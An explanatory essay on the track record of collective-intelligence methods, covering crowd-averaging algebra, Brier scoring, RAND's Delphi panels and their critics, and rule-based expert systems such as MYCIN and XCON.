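# The track record of grand promises for collective-intelligence technologies

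## What was promised and how a promise can be checked

A collective-intelligence technology is a method or tool that combines the knowledge or judgments of many people or programs into one answer. Juries and elections do something similar, but since the 1950s researchers have designed procedures specifically for this purpose and promised that they would bring sounder policy, better business plans, and quicker settlement of scientific disputes. The premise is that the knowledge needed for a decision is often already scattered among people who never meet, or who meet and defer to the most senior person in the room.

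The main kinds of collective-intelligence technology differ in how they collect information. In a Delphi panel, experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules its builders have gathered from human specialists. Idea futures, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, are markets in which people bet on disputed claims, so that anyone can read the odds as the current consensus. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that anyone can read the price as a probability. Superforecasters are people with top scores in a forecasting tournament. The first came from a tournament that US intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015. An AI forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually with search tools and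 a fixed research procedure.

### Why pooling can work

The standard example is a competition at an English livestock show, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once butchered. The statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of the guesses in 1907. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found small copying errors in the published figures. The ox weighed 1,197 lb, not 1,198, and the median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,208 lb, not 1,207. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's actual weight.

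That is one ox, though, and a lucky one. How much of the effect anyone should expect to see again depends on a piece of algebra. Write each person's error as the group's error plus that person's distance from the group average. Square this and average it over everybody. The cross term vanishes, because distances from an average add up to zero, and what remains (as *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) sets out in a short derivation) is:

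(group average − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − group average)²

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this identity is exact and holds for any set of numbers.

If three people guess 40, 60 and 80 and the truth is 55, their squared errors are 225, 25 and 625, which average 291.7. The guesses lie 20, 0 and 20 away from their mean of 60, so their average squared distance from it is 266.7. Subtracting that from 291.7 leaves 25, the square of the group's error of 5. Most of the individual error came from guesses scattering on both sides of their mean, and averaging removed that part.

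If they instead guess 70, 80 and 90, and the truth is still 55, the average squared error is 691.7 and the spread is only 66.7. The difference is 625, the square of the group's error, because the group's average guess of 80 is 25 too high. Everyone guessed too high, and averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

People have read more into the identity than it contains. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that it only stops the group from doing worse than its average member, and many members may still beat the group. (In the second example, the person who guessed 70 beat the group and the person who guessed 80 tied with it.) Disagreement also isn't good in itself. If the first three guesses were 20, 60 and 100, the spread would quadruple, but the mean would still be 60 and the group's error would be the same, because the individual errors would grow by as much as the spread. *Fatal errors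 and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection to the social scientist Scott Page's argument that large diversity implies small error.

A group is more accurate when its members' mistakes point in different directions. Statisticians measure this by the correlation between errors. If n forecasters are equally good, have no systematic bias, and each pair's errors have correlation r, then the expected squared error of their average is r + (1 − r)/n times that of one forecaster. Ten forecasters cut it to a tenth if r is zero, but only to 64% if r is 0.6, and at that correlation even a thousand cut it only to about 60%.

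American pandemic forecasting hit a similar floor. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pooled 28 COVID-19 models between April 2020 and November 2021, and Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, note that the pool was only 1% more accurate than the best single model. In a subset of the case forecasts, they found that the models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.60, which they attribute to similar methods and shared surveillance data. The best single model is a harsh comparison, since nobody knew in April 2020 which one it would be. Compared with a forecast that repeats the latest figure, the pool's error was 34% lower and the median model's was 13% lower.

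AI models share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of three older models from three companies correlated at 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation is luck, since two forecasters who both sensibly say 70% will both miss whenever the less likely outcome happens. But the result still suggests that asking a second model is a poor substitute for asking a second person with different information.

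The choice of average also matters. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) favor the median over the mean on most counts, partly because a few absurd guesses of a million pounds would not have moved Galton's median. But either rule can produce inconsistent answers when the questions are related. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and each expert's GDP estimate equals the product of the other two figures. The medians are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion, but the product of the first two is €2,756 billion. The panel's combined figures are therefore inconsistent, and none of the three experts holds that set of figures.

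### Scoring a probability

Most of these technologies produce probabilities, and a single outcome can't prove a probability between 0 and 100% right or wrong. If a forecaster says 80% and the event doesn't happen, the forecaster may have judged badly, or this may be the one time in five when an event with an 80% chance doesn't happen.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a meteorology paper, proposed the score that forecasters still use. Today's version for yes/no questions is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Some older studies use that formula,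 so a score of 0.30 in one of them is 0.15 in today's version.

The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while rounding up to 100% gives 0.30, which is worse. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a simpler rule, which awarded the probability placed on the actual outcome, would reward the rounding. They also concede that the Brier score is hard to interpret because its units are squared probabilities, which few people understand intuitively.

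A bigger problem is that a Brier score depends on the questions. If an event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% will score about 0.05, which looks excellent but takes no skill beyond knowing the long-run rate. A Brier score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score on the same questions.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This is easy to check, given enough forecasts. Brier's paper includes a table of 85 rain forecasts in which the forecasters were overconfident, since it rained on only half the occasions when they put the chance at 80% or higher.

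But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without ever telling a wet day from a dry one. In Brier's example of ten occasions, three of them rainy, a flat 30% would have scored 0.21 on today's scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095. The actual forecasts did better because they told the occasions apart, an ability statisticians call discrimination or, confusingly, resolution.

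Tournaments and markets use "resolution" in a different sense, to mean settling a question as true or false by criteria fixed beforehand. "Will Greenland move toward independence?" cannot be resolved this way. One tournament question that can be, listed by Aitchison and colleagues, was whether Greenland's government would officially name a date for an independence vote before July 2025. It did not. This question is much narrower than the one a foreign ministry would want answered.

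### Four tests

A promise of better judgment includes several claims that need separate evidence. Checking it means finding out whether the method is more accurate than a fair alternative, which kinds of questions this holds for, whether institutions keep using the method, and whether it improves their decisions.

A method can pass any of these tests and fail the next. Accurate election forecasts three months ahead are little evidence that a method can forecast wars ten years ahead or answer questions with no agreed resolution. A method may do well across many subjects, yet a company may drop it when the manager who championed it leaves. It may also stay in use for decades without anyone acting on its output. A method can also pass a later test without passing an earlier one, since an institution can keep using a method whose accuracy no one has measured.

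Meteorologists made a similar distinction between accuracy and effect. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much it benefits the people who use it to make decisions. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, analyzes the simplest case, a choice between paying for protection and risking a loss. Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost for $1,000 and would lose $10,000 if frost struck it unprotected. Protection is worth the money whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. If a new method correctly raises the forecast from 40% to 70%, the forecast is more accurate but no more valuable to the grower, who would have protected the orchard either way.

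Effect is also the hardest of the four to measure. Evaluators can calculate a Brier score from the forecasts and outcomes alone, but to tell whether a technology improved a ministry's decisions, they have to know what the ministry would have decided without it.

### What makes a comparison fair

Most of the arguments start over whether a technology beats a fair alternative. The methods being compared should answer the same questions, on the same date, with the same information, but published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

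ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with people. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems now answer different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an obvious interest here, but the objection is sound.

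Researchers often test AI forecasters on past events to avoid waiting for new ones, but this can give away the answers in subtle ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no without forecasting anything, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could be settled before then only if she had died. Search engines also leak later information through old pages that someone has since updated.

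A program that can look up betting odds may match the bettors just by copying the odds, so the odds are the right baseline for judging it. According to *The copier line* (2026), 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price available to them.

A fair comparison also uses the same method of pooling forecasts for both groups. A popular claim is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traces this claim to a study that compared a research team's best pooling formula, applied to a large body of forecasters, with a prediction market among analysts. When the outside forecasters also used a market, the two groups did about equally well. Much of the 30% gap may therefore have come from the pooling formula rather than the forecasters themselves.

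### Which cases get looked at

Loudly promoted methods are a biased sample, because promotion tends to follow a striking early result, and such results are partly luck. If twenty equally good methods each get a noisy score, the top one will on average look nearly two standard errors better than it is, and its next trial will disappoint even though the method hasn't changed. (The researchers chose the formula behind the 30% figure after seeing the results, though they replied that several others came within 2% of it.) A list of celebrated methods also leaves out those that failed in obscurity and those that work but attract little attention. A string of disappointments among famous methods is therefore weak evidence against pooling judgments in general.

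Weather forecasting is one of the dull successes. Although it is not mainly a way of pooling opinions, it is the field where scored probability forecasts became routine. After about a decade of trials, the US Weather Bureau put rain probabilities into its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, recall that forecasters and the public both resisted the change at first but later accepted it. The earlier wording had been ambiguous. Stallard, in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, complained that some forecasters used "chance" for 50% and others for less than 20%. Conditions for numerical forecasts were unusually favorable. The event is sharply defined as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a given spot within a given period. Forecasters learn the outcome within a day or two and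 then forecast again. One agency employed them and could tell them all to use numbers. Half a year of forecasts in 1980 gave a sample of about 12,000, according to Wilks, who describes the calibration over many years as excellent. This record covers accuracy and use on a narrow range of questions. It has less evidence of effect, because Wilks's method calculates what forecasts would be worth to people who use them perfectly, not what people actually do with them.

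## Delphi panels: expert questionnaires at RAND and after

Delphi, the oldest of these methods, comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, that did much of its work for the US Air Force. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) dates the method to the late 1940s. In its earliest studies, RAND looked for better statistics for combining individual opinions. According to *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added the step that sets Delphi apart, feedback between rounds, in 1953.

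The first Delphi panel asked seven experts to choose the best industrial targets for an atomic attack and estimate how many bombs would cut munitions output by a set amount. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes how they answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and third. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at the start and about three times the lowest by the end. The experts still disagreed about what to bomb, since steel was the only industry on everyone's list. RAND kept the results out of print until 1962. The procedure had clearly brought the estimates closer together, but nobody could check whether it had made them more accurate.

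Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher explained the reasoning behind the method in a 1959 paper that Brown quotes. They argued that in a committee, specious arguments can win, and members are reluctant to abandon views they have stated publicly and tend to follow the majority. Questionnaires would weaken these pressures while still letting experts learn from one another's reasons.

The case for using Delphi in policy rested on the lack of anything better. Gordon and Helmer (1964) say in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that governments already make plans for schools, cities and weapons that run decades ahead and depend on somebody's guess about the future. They argue that it would be better to collect the guesses systematically from people who know the subject, and that even a slight gain in reliability would be worth having. By this standard, Delphi's forecasts for the year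 2000 only have to be less wrong than whatever a planner would otherwise have assumed. But someone still has to show that they are less wrong, which takes a long time for a forecast fifty years ahead.

### How a panel works

Suppose a city asks seven people who know its hospitals how many beds it will need in ten years. They never meet, and only the organizer knows who said what. Their first answers are 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,300, 1,600 and 3,000. The organizer tells everyone that the median is 1,100 and that the middle half of the answers runs from 900 to 1,600. The organizer then asks the two people outside that range to explain their answers.

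The person who said 3,000 writes that the city's population is aging fast, and the person who said 800 writes that surgeons are sending more patients home the same day. The organizer passes on both reasons without names, and everyone answers again. The 3,000 drops to 1,800, the 1,600 drops to 1,400, and the 800 rises to 900. The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 2,200 beds to 900, and the panel looks much more united.

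Yet the median is still 1,100, because nobody's estimate crossed it. If, for example, the person who said 1,000 found the point about aging persuasive and went up to 1,200, the median would rise to 1,200 too. Without a change like that, the second round produces more agreement but the same answer. If the city turns out to need 1,500 beds, the panel is as wrong as before but appears more certain.

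Real panels often add steps. In Brown's worked example, about the world's population in 2000, the experts also rate their own competence from 1 to 4. They criticize one another's reasons in the third round and see the counterarguments before giving their final estimates in the fourth. The panel's answer is the median of these final estimates. A forecasting textbook, OTexts' *The Delphi method*, suggests 5 to 20 experts.

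The designers meant each part of this procedure to correct a known fault of committees. Anonymity is meant to stop the loudest or most senior member from swaying the rest. Dalkey remarks that there is very little correlation between how forcefully people talk and how much they know. Sending everything through an organizer cuts out talk that serves personal interests and has little to do with the problem. Dissenters never have to give in, because the final step takes a median and their answers count as they stand. This mattered to Dalkey because the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown how badly group pressure can distort judgment.

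Delphi doesn't remove that pressure entirely. Telling people where the median lies nudges them toward it, and Gordon and Helmer admit to a "milder form of anonymous social pressure." Helmer also thought a panel could be useful without agreeing. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* quotes a 1967 paper in which he said that a panel split into two camps would still have clarified the reasoning behind each position.

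### The 1964 study

Delphi became widely known through Gordon and Helmer's study, in which they asked six panels about the next ten to fifty years. The subjects were scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents had ties to RAND, with 35 working there and 7 consulting for it. There were four rounds about two months apart, and each panel returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round.

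For most of the technical items, the report gives the median year by which the experts thought the event had an even chance of happening. Here are some of these forecasts, roughly compared with what happened.

| Event | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | In service by 1969 |
| Effective birth control by pill or other cheap, simple means | 1970 | Happened; the pill was already on sale |
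| Controlled nuclear fusion as a power source | 1986 | No commercial power yet |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | Has not happened |
| General immunization against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | Has not happened |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | First clear successes of gene therapy around 2000 |
| Commercial travel around the world by ballistic rocket | 2000 | Has not happened |
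| Breeding of intelligent animals for low-grade labor | 2020 | Has not happened |

The gene forecast was remarkably good for 1964, when molecular biology was still young. But the forecasts overall tended to be too early, especially those about space. Gordon and Helmer's summary describes a permanent Moon base and crewed flybys of Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. The experts answered in 1963 and early 1964, when the Apollo program was expanding quickly. If they all assumed that pace would continue, taking the median of their answers could not remove the shared error.

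The panels were too cautious about some things. They expected people to start receiving and printing newspapers at home after 2000, but by then anyone with an internet connection and a printer could already do it.

The panel's world population forecasts are the easiest to check because they are numbers. The panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, and the actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. It started from a birth rate of 36 per thousand and a death rate of 19. Simply holding both rates constant from 1963 gives about 5.8 billion people in 2000, which is closer to the actual figure than the panel's forecast. The panel correctly predicted that birth rates would fall, but it expected them to fall further and sooner than they did.

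The automation panel's forecast about machine intelligence depended heavily on the wording. The original item was about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never." The organizers then replaced it with an item about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150," and the median answer was 1995. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000.

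Gordon and Helmer offer this as an example of how clearer wording can produce agreement, and it is one. But the panel had also ended up with a much easier question, so the final date is not a revised opinion about the original event. Even the easier event came decades late. No machine of 1990 could sit down to an ordinary printed IQ test, and general programs that could read and answer one arrived only with the language models of the 2020s. (Modern surveys of AI researchers have had similar trouble with wording.)

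Elsewhere in the study, the median date for wide social acceptance of personality-changing drugs likewise went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds, while the organizers reworded the item and panel members came and went. Across all the repeated questions, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to about five-eighths of its original width. Part of that narrowing came from experts reconsidering, and part must have come from changes in the questions and the membership. Gordon and Helmer themselves thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and they did not claim that the predictions were reliable.

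### Agreement and accuracy

In 1968 nobody could yet check Delphi forecasts for 1990, so Dalkey tested the method on questions whose answers were already in an almanac. RAND paid students, mostly from UCLA, to estimate figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or the number of women marines at the end of World War II. The students didn't know the answers but usually knew something relevant, which is roughly the position of an expert facing a question about the future. The groups had between 11 and 30 members. Between rounds they normally saw the median and the middle half of the previous answers.

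First-round estimates for the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After one round of feedback, the group's median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, unchanged on 80 and further away on 51. That split is too uneven to be due to chance, but the gain was modest. Dalkey calls it "not particularly impressive," and the median got no closer to the truth on 131 of the 220 questions.

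The gain seemed to come from which students changed their answers. Those whose first answers were far from the median were the most likely to change them, and those who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate. So when the others moved toward the middle, they tended to bring the group's average closer to the answers of the students who knew more. Dalkey could not explain a second, weaker effect. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed more, as if a second look had brought out knowledge they hadn't used the first time.

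Agreement grew much faster than accuracy. In the first round, the groups that disagreed most also had the largest average errors, so the spread of answers was a useful warning. After feedback, a given amount of spread went with a larger error than before, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. The final range of answers is the figure most likely to be reported, but it makes the panel look more certain than it should. The first-round range is a better guide to how much the experts know. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, notes that most of the convergence takes place between the first and second rounds.

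The feedback may not have caused the gain. People may improve simply by thinking twice, and a count of changes from one round to the next can't separate the two explanations. Brown reports an earlier RAND test, from 1964, in which staff members answered 20 almanac questions in two groups, one with feedback and one without. The feedback group reached a sharper consensus, but by the second round its answers were no more accurate than the other group's. The group without feedback also converged somewhat. The test was small and could easily have missed a small benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that hearing from others is what makes a panel more accurate.

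Helmer and Rescher had placed great weight on the exchange of reasons, but it did not improve accuracy when Dalkey tested it. He had one group write out and read the reasons for outlying answers while another saw only the numbers, and the first group was no more accurate. However, the participants were students guessing the number of telephones in Africa, and they had little to teach one another. The result may be less applicable to a panel of specialists in which one member knows a decisive fact.

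Delphi did somewhat better against ordinary meetings. In one of Dalkey's experiments, groups of five answered some questions by questionnaire and others in discussion. The questionnaires gave the better answer on 13 of 20 questions, a split that could easily be luck. In another experiment, students talked the questions over in twos and threes after a round of feedback. The discussion improved the overall median on nine questions and worsened it on eight.

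Robert Campbell got a clearer result when he had students in two graduate seminars forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. Half of each seminar used Delphi, and the other half talked freely and used whatever methods they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 of the series, and the other forecasts were more accurate on two. This is the best evidence for Delphi from the period, partly because the students were making real forecasts. But economic series tend to rise and fall together, so 16 of them from a single quarter amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

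### Sackman's critique

By this time companies and public agencies were using Delphi far more widely than the evidence justified. Brown describes a study at TRW, an American technology company, in which 27 technologists listed about 400 events that might affect the company's business over the next 20 years. Dalkey guessed in 1969 that well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or being planned. Five years later Sackman wrote of hundreds of published studies, in fields from medicine to education.

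RAND itself published Sackman's report, a severe attack on Delphi. After examining about 150 studies, Sackman charged that their organizers chose "experts" by no repeatable rule and that laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable from the experts'. He also objected that panelists gave snap judgments on complicated matters in reply to vague questions. He thought the reported consensus was closer to group suggestion, because organizers had shown panelists the majority view and invited them to change their answers. Hardly anyone, he found, had tested the forecasts against events. Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice," and recommended that governments and companies drop it until experiments had established its soundness.

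Sackman judged Delphi partly by the professional standards for opinion questionnaires, which call for proper sampling from a defined population. Such sampling makes sense for a survey of what engineers think, but it matters less when the aim is to get the best available answer from a few people chosen for their knowledge. The charge of group suggestion is harder to dismiss, because Dalkey's own data had shown answers moving toward the median much more strongly than toward the truth. The complaint about missing tests was also correct for most long-range studies. Sackman conceded that the argument did not prove most Delphi results wrong, and did not compare Delphi systematically with other forecasting methods.

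Delphi's defenders had their best argument about that last gap, and Gordon and Helmer had made it ten years earlier. They wrote that vague questions and uncertain expertise cause at least as much trouble when a decision-maker consults experts informally. Without Delphi, decision-makers would still rely on expert guesses, but they would no longer see how people had arrived at them.

Another defense was that long-range forecasts can be useful even when they are often wrong. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, argues that a forecast's value lies in separating genuine uncertainty from uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. It is reasonable to want this from a panel, but too much convergence does the most harm here, because it makes an open question look nearly settled.

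Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi to review their predictions in the light of the years since. The forecasts turned out to have been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the whole project. This is only one study, but the optimism it found matches the errors in the 1964 space forecasts.

### What panels do now

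Delphi survived all this, and much of its later use has been in medicine. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* traces its spread from Cold War military questions to the health sciences. *Finding consensus on frailty assessment in acute care through Delphi method*, a typical example, describes using a panel to agree on how hospitals should assess frail patients, and calls the method useful where evidence is lacking or contradictory. The organizers set a stopping rule in advance and continue the rounds until the panel agrees.

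That is a different job from the one RAND had in mind. A forecast of fusion power by 1986 can eventually be checked against events, but a recommendation about assessing frailty can be tested only by whether patients do better in hospitals that follow it. Agreement was once supposed to be a sign that the panel was approaching the truth, but in this kind of work it has become what the panel is meant to produce. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* (2023) observes that people often treat expert consensus as "evidence" to combine with other data. Agreement on a guideline is useful because doctors who can't agree on a procedure won't follow it. But Dalkey's results suggest that a narrow range of final answers shouldn't be counted as further support for them.

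Researchers also still use Delphi panels for forecasting, and some repeat the old claims. *US primary care in 2029*, a survey of experts on how machine learning will change family medicine, states without qualification that Delphi polls give more accurate predictions than other forecasting methods. RAND's experiments came nowhere near supporting that, because they compared Delphi with its own first round and with ordinary discussion, not with statistical models, markets or the scored tournaments that came later.

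### Delphi on the four tests

Delphi partly delivered on accuracy. A panel's median is likely to be more accurate than the estimate of one expert picked at random, but this is true of any median, and an organizer can get one from a single round at much lower cost. Further rounds improved accuracy slightly in Dalkey's experiments and not measurably in the RAND test with a proper control group.

The evidence that Delphi can be applied widely is weaker. It comes mainly from almanac questions and one quarter's economic figures, whereas Delphi's promoters wanted to use it to forecast events decades away. The 1964 panels did poorly on several of the largest questions of that kind.

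The strongest part of Delphi's record is its continued use. Institutions have run panels for some seventy years, and few of the other methods have lasted as long. Accuracy can't be the main reason, since so few of these institutions ever checked it. The method is cheap, needs no meeting, and gives every participant a say. Dalkey also found that participants accepted a Delphi result more readily than a consensus reached face to face, and he considered this a real advantage in making policy.

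That acceptance is the closest this early work comes to evidence that Delphi had an effect. It could help an agency act on a poor judgment as easily as on a sound one. RAND's experiments examined only the panels' answers, not any decisions based on them.

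## Expert systems: specialists' knowledge written as rules

A Delphi panel has to bring its experts together again for every new question. Researchers who built expert systems wanted to question specialists once, write their knowledge down as if-then rules, and let any hospital or factory run the rules as a program. A clinic with no infectious-disease specialist could then use the judgment of several.

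Building an expert system is a looser kind of pooling than taking a panel's median. The builders have to settle most disagreements before anyone uses the program, and users can't see from its advice how far the experts differed. The number of experts varied a lot. Stanford University's medical program MYCIN drew on specialists' clinical experience, published case series and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals. XCON, the best-known commercial system, started from one engineer's explanations and two manuals.

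Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who led much of the early work on expert systems, believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional's decisions. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might use such systems to take the lead in computing. Feigenbaum wanted the United States to respond with "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future," as quoted in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

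### How rules produce advice

Stanford researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, first for blood infections and then for meningitis. Doctors often have to start treating these illnesses before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they need to weigh incomplete clues. Here is a simplified rule in MYCIN's style:

*If* the patient has meningitis, *and* the headache and other neurological symptoms began at least a week before admission, *then* there is evidence (0.6) that the cause is tuberculosis.

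The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A factor of 1 means the conclusion is certain, −1 means it is certainly false, and 0 means the evidence points neither way. (MYCIN did use the length of the illness as a clue to tuberculosis, but the numbers here are only an illustration.)

The program works backward from the conclusion. To decide whether tuberculosis is likely, it finds all the rules that bear on tuberculosis and checks their conditions, asking the doctor for any missing facts. The doctor can also ask it to explain a recommendation, a feature that Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) stressed when describing the system to hospital pharmacists.

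Suppose a second rule gives a factor of 0.5 because the patient lives with someone who has tuberculosis. The first rule left a gap of 0.4 between the evidence and certainty, and the second closes half of that gap:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. More evidence in favor raises the total, but never above 1.

The formula treats each rule as separate evidence, so the problem of correlated errors also arises within a single program. If the second clue had been a fever that also began a week before admission, both clues might have come from the same slow illness, but the total would still have been 0.8. The experts writing the rules had to notice such overlaps themselves.

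Certainty factors also aren't probabilities. Nobody had shown that conclusions with a factor of 0.8 turned out true 80% of the time, so a Brier score for them would mean little. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the confidence estimates in expert systems as the results of arbitrarily assigned rules. The advice could still be sound, because a doctor who has to cover all the likely organisms may choose the same drugs whether the factor is 0.6 or 0.8.

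### Getting the rules out of people

Specialists can rarely dictate their knowledge as rules. Much of it is habit, and they may not know they are using it until they see someone get a case wrong. Builders therefore relied on a new intermediary, the knowledge engineer, who interviewed the expert and turned the answers into rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* traces the term "knowledge engineering" to Feigenbaum and says it came into general use only around 1975.

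XCON shows how the interviews went. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the program, which he called R1, to check and complete customers' orders for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that the prototype took about three months of one person's work. It had some 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott then gave it harder ones and showed the results to DEC's configuration experts. When an expert spotted a mistake, they discussed what the program should have done, which usually brought up several related points the expert had never mentioned. McDermott wrote a rule for each and tried more orders.

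Five months of this work tripled the number of rules to about 750. The program needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. This surprised McDermott, who had guessed that the prototype already contained half of the necessary knowledge. The experts were also wrong about two parts of the job, for which they had sworn that they had told him everything relevant.

A Delphi questionnaire would have missed most of this knowledge, because the experts could supply it only when they had a particular mistake to look at. But working from mistakes is slow, and it finds only the gaps that the test cases expose. Language models learn from written text instead of interviews, though much of what McDermott's experts knew was not written down.

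### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN had an unusually careful test. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its treatment choices with those of doctors on ten cases of meningitis. An earlier trial on blood infections had been hard to interpret, partly because it was not blind and because the specialists disagreed about the right treatment.

A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked the ten patients from hospital records. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. Five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student read the same written summaries that the researchers used to run MYCIN. They could consult any books and had no time limit. The researchers added the treatment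 each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case, including MYCIN's.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each judge first wrote down their own choice of treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

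| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists (average of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best of the five faculty specialists, who scored 62.5%. The result supports the claim that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as the specialists and much better than the student. Such a small lead, over only ten cases, doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist.

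Everyone's scores were low, and leading specialists rejected nearly half of what other specialists prescribed. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get approval from most of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many of the judges preferred to start with two drugs. In one of those cases, four of the eight judges had themselves chosen penicillin alone. MYCIN also tended to use fewer drugs than the doctors who had treated the patients. Like MYCIN, those doctors covered every treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

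Part of MYCIN's advantage came from being up to date. In one case the best treatment had appeared only in recent journals, and the Stanford team had already added it to the rules. A hospital that installed the program and never updated the rules would have lost that advantage within a few years.

MYCIN never entered routine care. In 1976 it was running only in a research setting, and in 1979 Yu and colleagues listed its acceptability to doctors, its effect on patients, its cost and its legal implications as open questions. The blind test could not answer any of them. The test began with a written summary, so someone had already examined the patient and decided which findings mattered. In a 1970s hospital, a busy doctor would have had to type those findings into a terminal and take responsibility for the advice.

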